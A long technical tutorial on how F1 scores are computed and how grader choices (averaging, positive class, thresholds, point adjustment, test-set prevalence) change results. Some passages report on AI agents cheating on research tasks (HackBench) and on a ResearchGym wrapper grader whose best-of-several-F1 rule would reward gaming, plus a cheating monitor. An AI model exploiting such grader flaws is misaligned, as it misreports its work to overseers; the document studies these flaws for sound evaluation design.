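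Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1. People usually choose macro F1 to give rare and common classes equal weight, and averaged F1 cannot be high when the F1 of every class is low. An advantage of the other formula is that random guessing scores about 1/n for n classes, whatever the guessing rates, which is not true of averaged F1. In a grader, though, this predictable baseline matters less than protection against a single lucky answer.

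Many builders use the formula their software provides. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the "macro" option computes averaged F1, according to the library's guide, *Metrics and scoring*. Mistakes are more likely when each side writes its own scoring code. Opitz cites Fang, Fang and Nguyen, a team in a 2023 contest who developed their system without knowing that the organisers calculated macro F1 from the averages of precision and recall.

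### Averages over transcripts and queries

A "macro" average can also be taken over groups other than classes. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), a study of language models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search, averages over search queries. *Gate AI* (2026), which evaluates the detection of attacks on language models, averages over the datasets that supplied the test items. Macro F1 can be calculated in the same two ways here, and the harmonic mean of the averaged precision and recall is again at least as high as the average of the F1 scores.

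A results table from October 2026 shows how much this can matter. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents HackBench, which tests how well models find the commands with which an AI agent cheated on a research task. The paper calculates precision, recall and F1 separately for each of 169 transcripts, then averages each score over the transcripts. This is per-sample F1, with each transcript as a sample and its cheating commands as the labels. Applying the F1 formula to the published mean precision and recall gives different results. The last column below gives these recomputed scores, which are not in the paper. Ranks are in brackets.

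| Model | Mean precision | Mean recall | Published F1 | Recomputed from the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 (1) | 71.1 (1) |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 (2) | 66.4 (2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 (3) | 60.9 (3) |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6 | 54.1 | 52.7 (4) | 55.3 (6) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 52.5 (5) | 56.6 (4) |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 57.9 | 50.9 (6) | 56.5 (5) |
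| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7 | 38.4 | 39.0 (7) | 41.3 (7) |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 (8) | 35.0 (8) |

Every model gains between 2.3 and 7.9 points in the recomputation. Kimi K3 falls from fourth to sixth, but the three models in fourth to sixth place are within two points of each other in both columns, so their order means little. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and these three matters more, because it grows from at most 2.1 points in the published column, where Li and colleagues group the four models together, to at least 4.3 points in the recomputation.

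The published method, averaging over transcripts, is reasonable for this test. The transcripts contain 1,312 cheating commands, but one transcript has 383 of them, while the median transcript has one. If the researchers had pooled all commands into a micro F1, that one transcript would have supplied 29% of the commands to find. Averaging over transcripts gives it the same weight as any other. Readers can interpret the recomputation because Li and colleagues state their method in the text.

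*TaxoBench* (2026), a test of whether research agents can find and organise the literature for a survey article, mixes the two approaches in one table. Its recall pools the papers from all surveys, its precision is an average over surveys, and its F1 is the harmonic mean of those two figures. According to an appendix, the researchers compared six possible definitions of recall with their published figures to confirm which one the table used. Averaging recall over surveys would have raised it by 0.5 to 1.7 points without changing the order of the agents. However, an outsider who knew only that the score was called "F1" would have had to try many combinations to reproduce the table.

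### What averaged F1 does not treat equally

Researchers often justify macro F1 by saying that it treats all classes equally. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), a study of language models that classify software requirements, gives this reason for reporting it on imbalanced datasets. Opitz points out that the phrase can mean either that each class has the same weight in the mean or that the score doesn't depend on how many items each class has. Macro F1 treats classes equally only in the first sense, because a class's precision falls when there are more items of other classes to confuse with it.

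For example, suppose Model D's recall stays at 0.700 for "unsafe" and 0.944 for "safe" while the share of unsafe messages in the test set changes.

| Share unsafe | F1, "unsafe" | F1, "safe" | Averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.194 | 0.970 | 0.582 |
| 0.1 | 0.636 | 0.955 | 0.796 |
| 0.5 | 0.797 | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The filter's recall on each class is the same in all three rows, but its averaged F1 ranges from 0.582 to 0.820. Its mean recall, also called balanced accuracy, is 0.822 in all three. Averaged F1 scores are therefore not comparable between test sets with different class shares, even though they weight every class equally.

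The formulas also differ in which mistakes they reward a developer for fixing. The table shows how much model D's score rises if it catches one more unsafe message or raises one fewer false alarm.

| Score | One more unsafe message caught | One false alarm fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.0011 | 0.0008 |
| Averaged F1 | 0.0034 | 0.0017 |
| F1 of averages | 0.0036 | 0.0016 |
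| F1, "unsafe" as positive class | 0.0062 | 0.0029 |

There are nine times as many safe messages as unsafe ones, so catching one more unsafe message would raise mean recall nine times as much as avoiding one false alarm. With averaged F1, the ratio is only about two. The right ratio depends on how much harm each mistake causes, but few people who choose averaged F1 have this ratio in mind.

Opitz shows that weighted F1 can rise when a classifier makes an additional mistake. The earlier model answers "unsafe" for all but one message. If someone adds an unsafe message to the test set and this model wrongly calls it safe, weighted F1 rises from 0.0202 to 0.0203. The new message increases the weight of "unsafe", the class on which the model does better, and this outweighs the effect of the mistake. A submission can't exploit this on a fixed test set, because the weights don't change and turning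 a correct answer into a wrong one never raises weighted F1. The problem matters when a builder adds items over time or compares scores from different test sets.

Few researchers explain their choice of average. Opitz examined 42 papers by organisers of SemEval, an annual series of language-processing contests, on classification tasks from the previous five years. Macro F1 was the most common score. Only 23.8% of the papers gave a formula for their score, and 73.8% gave no argument for choosing it or only a stock phrase such as "as is standard". Another 14.3% gave what Opitz considers a weak argument, usually that the classes were imbalanced, and about one in ten gave a sensible one. Contest papers may not be typical, but they set the scores that other people optimise.

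Class imbalance is a weak reason to choose macro F1, but recent work still uses it. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) chooses macro F1 because its labels are "slightly imbalanced", with 58 items in one class and 43 in another. Imbalance makes the choice of average matter more, but does not by itself favour any of them.

### Which average to use

Averaged F1 is suitable when every class matters in its own right, however rare. Heidelberg University's example is identifying gemstones found in the dirt, where rubies and emeralds are rare but should count as much as the common varieties of quartz. According to scikit-learn's documentation, classes are often not equally important, and macro averaging then puts too much emphasis on the typically poor results for a rare class.

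Micro F1 is suitable when every item matters equally. If a program routes a company's mail to its departments, and each misdirected letter causes the same delay, the right measure is the share of letters that reach the right department. The specification should then call it accuracy, since readers know what that means and are more likely to ask what a constant answer would score. Micro F1 is useful under its own name when there is a "none" class to leave out or when items can have several labels.

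The argument for weighted F1 is that a score should reflect how often each class will occur in deployment. tidymodels suggests a weighted average for a similar reason, since equal weights may be unrealistic when the classes are very unequal in size. But the weights come from the test set, so they are right only if its class shares match those in deployment. If they match, accuracy already reflects them, and Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy. If they don't, the builder should reweight the test items to give each class its expected share before calculating any score. Changing only the weights of the class F1 scores is not enough, because each class's precision would still reflect the class shares in the test set.

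The choice therefore depends on what should count equally:

| What should count equally | Score |
|---|---|
| Each item of one class that the model has to find | Binary F1 for that class |
| Each finding, where most items are "none" | Micro F1 without "none", with the "none" items kept in the test set |
| Each kind of finding, where most items are "none" | Averaged F1 without "none", with the "none" items kept in the test set |
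| Each class | Averaged F1 |
| Each item | Accuracy |
| Each document or transcript, where these contain different numbers of labels | Per-sample F1 |

The table omits weighted F1 and F1 of averages because they are useful in a new grader only for comparing its results with older ones. The filters in the running example have one class to find, so their grader should use binary F1 for "unsafe".

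## Fixing the details that the name F1 leaves open

A specification that asks for binary F1 on "unsafe" fixes the formula, but two programmers who follow it could still write graders that return different scores. They might accidentally treat different classes as positive, handle division by zero differently, or count different units, such as words and sentences. Some of these differences change a score by a few thousandths, while others give a useless model one of the highest scores.

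### The positive class

Software libraries differ in which class they treat as positive by default. The F1 function in Python's scikit-learn uses the label 1 unless the caller names another. The R package yardstick, part of tidymodels, uses the first level of a factor, which is normally 0 when the labels are 0 and 1. So if a data file codes "unsafe" as 1, the working filter, model D, scores 0.636 in scikit-learn and 0.955 in yardstick with default settings.

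Text labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" give some protection, because scikit-learn raises an error when neither label is 1. But programmers often convert text to numbers first, and scikit-learn's label encoder numbers the classes alphabetically. This correctly assigns 1 to "unsafe". If the labels are "harmful" and "harmless", however, "harmless" becomes 1, and the grader measures how well a model finds harmless messages.

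One of scikit-learn's practice datasets describes 569 breast tumours, 212 malignant and 357 benign, and codes malignant as 0 and benign as 1. With the default settings, F1 therefore measures how well a program detects benign tumours, and a program that always answers "benign" scores 714/926, or 0.771. The specification should name the positive class in words, and the code should pass it explicitly. As a check, a file that gives every item the negative label should score exactly 0.

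### Division by zero

F1 can be computed from counts as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is undefined only if all three counts are 0. The formula based on precision and recall is undefined in more cases. Model N's F1 for "unsafe" is 0 by the first formula, but because its precision is 0/0, a program that uses the second may get "not a number" and then skip the class when averaging. Model N's averaged F1 would then be 0.947, the F1 for "safe" alone, instead of 0.474. Skipping undefined values is a common default. According to yardstick's documentation, its multiclass precision drops undefined classes and prints a warning, which would give model N a mean precision of 0.900 instead of 0.450. Computing F1 from the counts is the simplest way to avoid this problem.

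F1 is still 0/0 for a class that never occurs in the test set and that the model never predicts. Suppose the two filters may also label a message "unclear", but none of the 1,000 test messages has that as its true label. The table shows model D's averaged F1 under four rules, first if D never uses "unclear", and then if D uses it for one safe message that it had classified correctly.

| Rule for "unclear" | Never used | Used once |
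|---|---|---|
| Score it 0 | 0.530 | 0.530 |
| Score it 1 | 0.864 | 0.530 |
| Leave it out if its F1 is undefined | 0.796 | 0.530 |
| Leave it out because no test item has it | 0.796 | 0.795 |

Scoring the class 0 lowers every submission's score and limits even a perfect one to 0.667. Scoring it 1 awards an unearned third of the marks. Under the third rule, a single stray answer changes the F1 of "unclear" from undefined to 0 and lowers the filter's score by 0.27. Only the last rule penalizes the stray answer in proportion to its importance, because the set of classes depends on the test labels and not on the predictions.

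By default, scikit-learn follows the third rule and averages over every class that appears in either the true labels or the predictions. If the caller passes a list of labels and a class on it has an undefined F1, the function returns 0 for that class with a warning. The zero_division parameter can change this value to 1 or leave the class out of the average. It has no effect on a class that the model predicted wrongly, since that class has a defined F1 of 0.

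Language models often trigger the problem by returning text that the grader can't read as a label. If the program records such an answer as "error", the default settings add a third class with an F1 of 0, and one unreadable answer in 1,000 lowers model D's averaged F1 by a third. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* handles unreadable answers in two ways. Its main score counts each one as a false positive and a false negative for all classes, which the paper calls equivalent to a random wrong answer. Taken literally, this rule is harsher, because a wrong answer adds one false negative to one class and one false positive to another. A second, "corrected" score drops the unreadable answers. The paper uses it only for diagnosis and warns that unreadable answers may not be spread evenly over the classes.

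Dropping unreadable answers would be a serious flaw in a grader that assigns rewards. If model D returned nonsense for the 80 messages it now gets wrong, it would have a perfect F1 on the other 920. In a binary grader, an unreadable answer to an unsafe message naturally counts as a false negative. The builder has to decide whether an unreadable answer to a safe message counts as a false positive. If it doesn't, a model can fail on safe messages without lowering its F1.

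Per-sample F1 scores each document separately and then averages the scores. When a document has nothing to find and the model correctly reports nothing, its F1 is 0/0. The value assigned to 0/0 therefore matters a great deal if most documents have nothing to find, for example 900 of 1,000.

| Rule for a clean document with no report | Perfect model | Model that never reports anything |
|---|---|---|
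| Score it 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Score it 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| Leave it out | 1.000 | 0 |

Only one of the three rules, leaving these documents out, gives both models a sensible score. A clean document with a false report still counts and gets an F1 of 0. The question does not arise in Li and colleagues' HackBench test because each of its 169 transcripts contains at least one cheating command, so its scores also cannot measure how often a model accuses an honest agent.

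### The list of classes in the average

When a task has many classes, some will usually be missing from the test set, and the rule for scoring them can affect macro F1 more than the quality of the model does. *Retrieval-Augmented Classification of Environmental Mitigations in Hydropower Licensing Documents* (2026) sorts the environmental measures in licensing documents into 135 categories, of which only 53 occur in the test set. The other 82 count as 0 in its macro F1, so a perfect system would score 53/135, or 0.393. A system with a macro F1 of 0.30 would score 0.76 if the average covered only the categories that occur. The paper states this ceiling, uses micro F1 as its main score, and adds macro F1 scores for rare and common categories, excluding absent ones.

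Automated medical coding systems read the notes on a hospital stay and assign standard codes for its diagnoses and treatments, chosen from thousands. For years, researchers compared these systems using a miscalculated macro F1. Edin, Junge and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, retrained the leading models on two large collections of hospital records. They found that earlier work had given codes that never occur in the test set a score of 0 and included them in the average. Correcting this doubled the macro F1, as expected if about half of the codes in the average were absent from the test set.

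If every model has the same absent classes, scoring them 0 multiplies all macro F1 scores by the same constant and leaves the ranking unchanged. But it can mislead people who compare papers with different conventions, or who set a pass mark without knowing the highest achievable score. A reader who saw a macro F1 of 0.10 on medical codes might conclude that the models fail on nearly all rare codes. Edin and colleagues confirm that rare codes are difficult for every model, but the old scoring halved macro F1 and so exaggerated the problem.

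Leaving absent classes out of the macro average has a drawback when items can have several labels. If a filter assigns a single wrong label, that counts as a false negative for the true class, whether or not the wrong label is on the list. But if a coding system adds an extra code to a correct set, the only error is a false positive for that code, and macro F1 ignores it when the code is not on the list. A system could add any number of absent codes without lowering its macro F1, so a grader for such a task should also report a micro F1 that counts all codes.

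A class may also be missing because the grader uses only part of the test set. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* reports an averaged F1 of 0.9245 over its eight defect classes, computed on defective wafers only. If the average had used scikit-learn's default list of classes instead of a fixed one, classifying one defective wafer as "Nonpattern" would have added a ninth class with an F1 of 0 and lowered the score to about 0.82.

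The full convention can fit in about a paragraph, as it does in *Vision Transformer Ensembles for Panoramic Street Segmentation* (2026), a paper on labelling every pixel of a street image. The paper gives the formula in counts, sets a score with a zero denominator to 0, and averages over all 32 classes, including one called "Void". Each class missing from both the labels and the predictions therefore counts as 0 and lowers the highest possible score by 1/32, or about 0.031. To catch differences that the written convention might miss, the researchers can also compare programs directly, and here their own scoring code and the dataset's published program gave identical results on 103 synthetic confusion matrices.

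### The unit that the grader counts

A grader of text can count words, names, sentences or whole documents. Suppose an article contains 20 names of three words each, and a program finds all of them but always leaves out the first word. If the grader counts words, the program has 40 true positives, 20 false negatives and no false positives, for an F1 of 0.80. If the grader counts names and requires an exact match, all 20 answers are wrong and the F1 is 0. Counting words suits a program that highlights names for a human reader. If the program looks each name up in a database, exact matching is more suitable.

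*SHAM-Bench* (2026) tests programs that detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's output. People marked the hallucinated passages, and the benchmark reports scores for both tokens (the words or word fragments that a model processes) and sentences. A token or sentence counts as positive if any part of it overlaps a marked passage. A program can score well at one level and poorly at the other. If a 25-token sentence contains five hallucinated tokens, a program that flags the whole sentence is correct at the sentence level but has a token precision of 0.20 and a token F1 of 0.33.

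Counting tokens also gives long passages more weight. Suppose a response contains one invented passage of 40 tokens and ten wrong dates of two tokens each. A program that finds only the long passage has a recall of 40/60 by token, but 1/11 by passage. If the wrong dates would do users more harm, developers who optimize token F1 will tend to prioritize the less harmful error.

The builder also has to say what counts as a match when people disagree about the true label. *PolERo* (2026), a study of how Romanian politicians evade questions, uses two rules. When a model sorts answers into three levels of clarity, its label must match the majority of the annotators. When it sorts them into nine types of evasion, a match with any one annotator is enough, because the researchers regard the differences as valid interpretations. The majority label serves as the truth only if the model matches no annotator.

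The lenient rule is reasonable, but it makes the true label depend on the prediction. If two annotators chose "deflection" and one chose "partial answer", the item can count as a deflection for one model and a partial answer for another, depending on what each predicted. The number of items in each class then differs between models, and so do the denominators of their F1 scores. The rule also helps guessers. If annotators gave an item three different labels, a random guess among nine types has a 3 in 9 chance of being right instead of 1 in 9. The uninformed baseline therefore needs the same matching rule as the submissions.

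### Point adjustment, or how random alarms reached the state of the art

A particularly damaging choice of unit comes from anomaly detection, where a program monitors a series of measurements, such as the load on a server, and flags the points at which something is wrong. Faults usually last for a while, so the positive points come in segments. An engineer needs only one alarm per fault, so it seems unfair to penalise a program for missing the rest of the segment. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications* (Xu, Chen et al., 2018) therefore used a procedure later called point adjustment. If a program flags at least one point in a faulty segment, the grader treats every point in that segment as flagged. It leaves points outside the faulty segments unchanged.

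The procedure counts a lucky hit once for every point in the segment, but counts a false alarm only once. Suppose 500 of 10,000 points are faulty, in five segments of 100, and a program flags 2% of all points at random.

- Without adjustment, it has about 10 true positives and 190 false positives, and its F1 is 0.03.
- The chance of at least one flag in a segment of 100 points is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.87.
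- After adjustment, the program has about 434 true positives, 66 false negatives and the same 190 false positives, for an F1 of about 0.77.

Adjustment inflates F1 more when the faulty segments are longer. If the 500 faulty points form a single segment, flagging 1% of the points at random gives an adjusted F1 of about 0.91. Without adjustment, guessing can reach at most 0.095, by flagging every point.

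Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that this happens on the field's standard datasets. With point adjustment, random scores could rival or beat the best published methods, which made many of the reported advances indistinguishable from chance. Point adjustment had also hidden that the existing methods were hardly better than a trivial baseline. Without it, an untrained neural network did about as well as they did.

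Kim and colleagues proposed adjusting a segment only if the program flags at least K% of its points. Setting K to 0 gives the old procedure, while 100 removes the adjustment entirely. They suggest summarising the results over all values of K so that nobody can pick a convenient one. In the example above, random flags would almost never cover 20% of a segment, so with K at 20 the score would fall back to 0.03.

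Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had already proposed a simpler solution in *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*. Their composite score combines recall counted by segment with precision counted by point. A detector that raises one alarm per fault, which is all some engineers need, gets full credit for recall, but long segments no longer inflate its precision. The random program in the example has a segment recall of 0.87 and a point precision of 0.05, so its composite score is about 0.09.

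Researchers kept using point adjustment despite these criticisms. Two years after Kim and colleagues' paper, *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) still criticized the persistent use of flawed metrics and urged researchers to compare complex models with simple baselines. Point adjustment probably persists because a new method scored without it looks far worse than published rivals scored with it. Anyone who changes the unit therefore also has to rescore the older methods, which requires their stored predictions.

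### Other quantities called F1

Some question-answering tests use the name F1 for scores that don't measure how well a model detects a class. In SQuAD, a reading test by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. The grader removes punctuation and articles, then computes F1 from the precision and recall of the remaining words. If a question has several reference answers, the grader uses the highest F1. It then averages the scores over all questions.

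This score gives partial credit for matching words, whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose the reference is "in the autumn of 1989". The answer "in the autumn of 1998" shares three of four words and scores 0.75, although the year is wrong. The correct answer "1989" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/4, so it scores only 0.40. Class imbalance doesn't affect the score, so the baselines for binary F1 don't apply.

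SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 benchmark of short factual questions, grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that gets 400 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines 400 has shares of 0.40 and 0.667, and an F-score of 0.50.

The formula is similar enough to binary F1 that it rewards guessing in the same way. With N questions it equals 2 × correct / (N + attempted), so attempting one more question raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. The model in the example should answer any question on which it has more than a 25% chance, even though three in four of its least certain answers would be wrong. A specification that asks for "F1" on a question-answering task should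 give the formula, because a programmer might reasonably implement any of the three.

### Folds and seeds

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation. They divide the data into parts, called folds, train a model on all but one, test it on the remaining one, and repeat until each fold has been the test set. They can then calculate F1 for each fold and take the mean, apply the F1 formula to the mean precision and mean recall, or add up the true positives, false positives and false negatives from all folds and calculate F1 once.

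Suppose each of ten folds has 100 messages, one of them unsafe. A filter catches seven of the ten unsafe messages and raises five false alarms. The table shows the filter's score for three ways the false alarms could be spread over the folds, with undefined values scored as 0.

| Where the five false alarms fall | Mean of the fold F1 scores | F1 of mean precision and recall | F1 from total counts |
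|---|---|---|---|
| In five different folds with a catch | 0.533 | 0.548 | 0.636 |
| All in one fold with a catch | 0.629 | 0.656 | 0.636 |
| Only in the three folds with a miss | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.636 |

The filter makes the same number of errors of each kind in all three rows, but the first two scores depend on which messages share a fold. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz (2010) compared these methods and found that papers and software packages used different ones without mentioning it, and that every method except adding up the counts gave biased results, especially when the classes were very unequal. Adding up the counts also avoids most undefined values, because a fold without any positive items just adds its false alarms to the total.

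The same question arises wherever the test data come in groups. The street segmentation paper computes its score from one confusion matrix for all pixels rather than averaging over images. Averaging over groups is still right if each group should count equally, as with HackBench's transcripts. Folds are different because they divide the data arbitrarily.

When researchers train a model with several random seeds, the grader should calculate F1 for each seed and report the mean and the spread. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights, so researchers use several to see how much the score depends on luck. The resulting models all predict the same test items, and adding up their counts would hide this variation. With five folds and three seeds, the grader would add up the counts from the five folds for each seed, then average the three resulting F1 scores.

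### The decision threshold

If submissions are probabilities, someone has to choose the threshold above which an item counts as positive. A fixed threshold of 0.5 is simple but often too high for F1. At 0.5, the weaker of the two filters in the earlier threshold example would flag nothing and score an F1 of 0, although it can reach 0.35 at a lower threshold.

Tuning the threshold on validation data, which are labelled examples separate from the training and test data, solves this problem if the class shares are the same as in the test set. Suppose the developer of the better filter in that example tunes it on a balanced validation set with the same kinds of messages. F1 there is 0.81 if the filter flags only the messages with a probability of 0.70, and 0.89 if it also flags those with 0.20, so the developer chooses the lower threshold. On the test set, where only 10% of the messages are unsafe,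 that choice lowers F1 from 0.70 to 0.60.

Picking the threshold on the test set itself gives the highest F1, which papers on anomaly detection often report as "best F1". This figure describes what the model could achieve with the right threshold, which nobody knows in deployment. Picking the threshold this way also raises the scores of submissions that can't distinguish between the classes. A filter that gives every message a probability of 0.1 scores 0 at a threshold of 0.5, but it would score 0.182 if the grader searched for the best threshold, because that threshold flags every message.

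The advantage of tuning on the test set grows with the number of thresholds. A system that assigns thousands of medical codes could have a separate threshold for each, and the best threshold for a code with two or three test cases mostly fits noise. Edin and colleagues gave all models the same set-up, including threshold tuning, because poor configurations had put some models at a disadvantage in earlier comparisons. Someone without access to the labels can also tune on the test set. If a contest allows 20 submissions and returns a score for each, a participant can submit the same model with 20 different thresholds and keep the best.

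The safest rule is to have participants submit labels instead of probabilities and to count only one submission from each. If the grader has to apply the threshold, the specification should give its value, or state which data it is tuned on and which score the tuning maximises.

### A grader that took the best of several F1 scores

Each of these choices creates a variant of F1, and a grader that computes several variants and keeps the highest inflates the score. A task in *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) shows by how much this can happen. ResearchGym tests whether AI agents can do research. It takes five prize-winning or highlighted conference papers from 2025 and removes the new method from each paper's code. The agent must then invent a method that beats the remaining baselines.

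One of the five tasks concerns text about materials science. Ordinary tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, tend to break rare chemical names into meaningless fragments. The agent must design a better one for a fixed language model with a vocabulary of 31,090 tokens, mainly to improve the recognition of scientific terms in two datasets, SOFC and MatScholar. The task description specifies macro F1 for SOFC and micro F1 for MatScholar, with five folds and three seeds.

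Li and colleagues used this task in 2026 to collect transcripts of agents at work. They added their own wrapper, a grader that turned the agent's results into a reward by comparing an F1 score on SOFC with a threshold. The grader did not rerun the evaluation, so it relied on figures from the agent's own runs. In an audit published in October 2026, they report that the grader took the maximum of the micro F1, the macro F1 and the F1 values of all individual seeds, and compared it with a threshold equal to the micro F1 of one existing tokenizer.

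On SOFC, macro F1 tends to be higher than micro F1, so the comparison favoured the submission. Garikaparthi and colleagues report a micro F1 of 80.9 and a macro F1 of 83.0 for the baseline. The table shows the rule applied, with an assumed floor of 80.9, to that baseline, to a weaker published tokenizer called PickyBPE, and to the best SOFC result by an agent in the original ResearchGym experiments.

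| Tokenizer | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | Higher of the two | Margin over 80.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.9 | 83.0 | 83.0 | +2.1 |
| PickyBPE | 78.8 | 81.0 | 81.0 | +0.1 |
| Agent's tokenizer | 82.3 | 80.3 | 82.3 | +1.4 |

The baseline would beat itself by 2.1 points. PickyBPE would pass too, although it is about two points below the baseline on both scores. The agent's tokenizer would also pass, although it is better than the baseline only on micro F1 and is 2.7 points worse on macro F1, the score the task description specifies for this dataset.

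Reporting the best seed instead of the average can raise the score a little more. The figures for PickyBPE are averages, and its macro F1 has a standard deviation of 0.7. If that is the variation between seeds, the best of three would be about 0.6 points above the average. The original paper's new method improves on the baseline by only 1.4 points of macro F1, so choosing the best seed could produce a good part of that improvement without a better method.

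The maximum probably comes from the wrapper, not from ResearchGym itself. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe a main score that averages the metrics, and they reported the agent's result above as a failure to beat the baseline on macro F1. They also built a program that inspects an agent's work for cheating. Its instructions list replacing a mean with a maximum, which the wrapper's grader does by design, among the major violations.

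Li and colleagues found the flaw by auditing the grader, so this does not show that any agent used it. An agent could have passed without noticing the flaw, through an honest attempt that reproduced the baseline. In training, such a grader would reward agents for changing nothing, and the transcripts would contain no suspicious command for a monitor to find.

To prevent this, the specification should name one variant before anyone sees a result, and the grader should apply it to both the baseline and the submission. If two variants matter, the grader can require a submission to beat the baseline on both. The agent's tokenizer would then have failed on macro F1, PickyBPE would have failed on both variants, and the baseline would have tied with itself.

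## Composing the held-out set: balance, stratification and size

Scores depend on which items are in the test set, even when the grader always applies the same formula. Changing only the share of positive items can move a model's F1 across almost the whole scale. F1 also varies by chance, and the amount of variation depends mostly on how many items of the rare class the set contains.

### How F1 depends on prevalence

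Two rates describe a binary classifier's errors regardless of class sizes. One is recall, written t here. The other is the false-alarm rate f, the share of negative items that the model flags. On n items with prevalence p, the model flags tpn positive items and f(1 − p)n negative ones. Dividing 2TP by the number of flagged plus positive items gives

F1 = 2pt / (pt + (1 − p)f + p)

For model D, t is 0.70 and f is 0.056. The table compares it with a more cautious filter that catches 50 of the 100 unsafe messages but raises nine false alarms, so its t is 0.50 and its f is 0.01.

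| Share unsafe | Precision, model D | F1, model D | F1, cautious filter | F1, always "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 0.583 | 0.636 | 0.629 | 0.182 |
| 0.01 | 0.113 | 0.194 | 0.402 | 0.020 |

Baygin and colleagues give a more extreme example, with recall fixed at 0.8 and the false-alarm rate at 0.1. As prevalence falls from 0.5 to 0.001, F1 falls from 0.842 to 0.016, while accuracy rises from 0.850 to 0.900.

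The ranking of the two filters also changes. Model D is clearly better on the balanced set, the two are almost level at a prevalence of 0.1, and the cautious filter scores twice as high at 0.01. In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) warn that researchers could exploit this by choosing the prevalence at which their method wins. They recommend plotting F1 against prevalence instead of reporting a single value. Prevalence affects other scores too. In *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, Li (2024) compared 18 scores on 156 simulated datasets and found that those less affected by prevalence ranked a group of models more consistently.

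F1 still depends on prevalence after it is rescaled against the best uninformed score. Model D's rescaled F1 is 0.392 at a prevalence of 0.5, 0.556 at 0.1 and 0.178 at 0.01.

### When the error rates change too

The formula assumes that t and f stay the same when the class mix changes. This is true on average if a builder removes half of the safe messages at random, but not if the kind of message changes along with the number. For example, a new filter upstream might remove the crudest threats, so that the remaining unsafe messages are fewer and harder to recognise. A builder who needs more safe messages might pick ones with violent words in them, which would raise the false-alarm rate. Baygin and colleagues caution that in real data a change in prevalence rarely leaves everything else the same.

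Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, tested a simple classifier on a widely used collection of real and fake news articles. On a random test split with 46.1% fake articles, its F1 was 0.991. On topics absent from its training data, where only 11.9% of the articles were fake, its F1 was 0.807. Verma then removed real articles at random from this second set until the share of fakes was again 46.1%, and F1 rose to 0.943. Verma attributes most of the original fall to the lower share of fakes and to a threshold that no longer suited it.

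The published figures imply that the false-alarm rate also rose on the new topics, from about 0.6% to about 5.5%, while recall fell from 0.988 to 0.950. If both rates had stayed the same, the formula would give an F1 of 0.973 at the lower prevalence. The change in prevalence therefore lowers F1 by less than two points at the old error rates but by almost 14 at the new ones. Most of the fall comes from the combination of lower prevalence and higher error rates, so no single figure for the effect of prevalence is correct.

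When Verma instead trained the classifier on older articles and tested it on newer ones, the share of fakes fell almost as far, to 11.3%. This time F1 returned to 0.991 once Verma matched the class shares, so the error rates had hardly changed. A builder can check the assumption only by comparing error rates on real samples from different sources or periods.

### Natural, equal and reweighted shares

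A test set with natural class proportions gives an estimate of the F1 a model would have in use. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, recommended using one where possible. But if a disease affects one person in 10,000, the test set needs about 10,000 healthy cases for each sick one. Researchers therefore often keep all the positives and discard most of the negatives, which makes precision and F1 too high. A detector with perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a precision of 0.99 on a balanced set, but only about 0.50 if one item in a hundred is positive.

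Equal shares of positives and negatives are useful when the score is accuracy, because a constant answer then gets only half the items right. They protect binary F1 much less, since always answering "positive" scores 0.667. The cautious filter scores slightly less than that on the balanced set, even though it classifies 74.5% of the messages correctly.

The builder can also collect plenty of items from both classes and then calculate what F1 would be at a stated prevalence. Siblini, Frry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, do this by giving each false positive a weight w. If p is the prevalence in the test set and r is the stated prevalence, then

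w = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − r) / r]

reweighted F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

On a set of 900 unsafe and 900 safe messages, model D would have 630 true positives, 270 false negatives and 50 false positives. At a stated prevalence of 0.1, w is 9 and F1 is 1,260/1,980, or 0.636, the same as on the original test set. At a prevalence of 0.01, w is 99 and F1 is 0.194. Reweighting lowers the score for always answering "unsafe" from 0.667 to 0.182 at a stated prevalence of 0.1.

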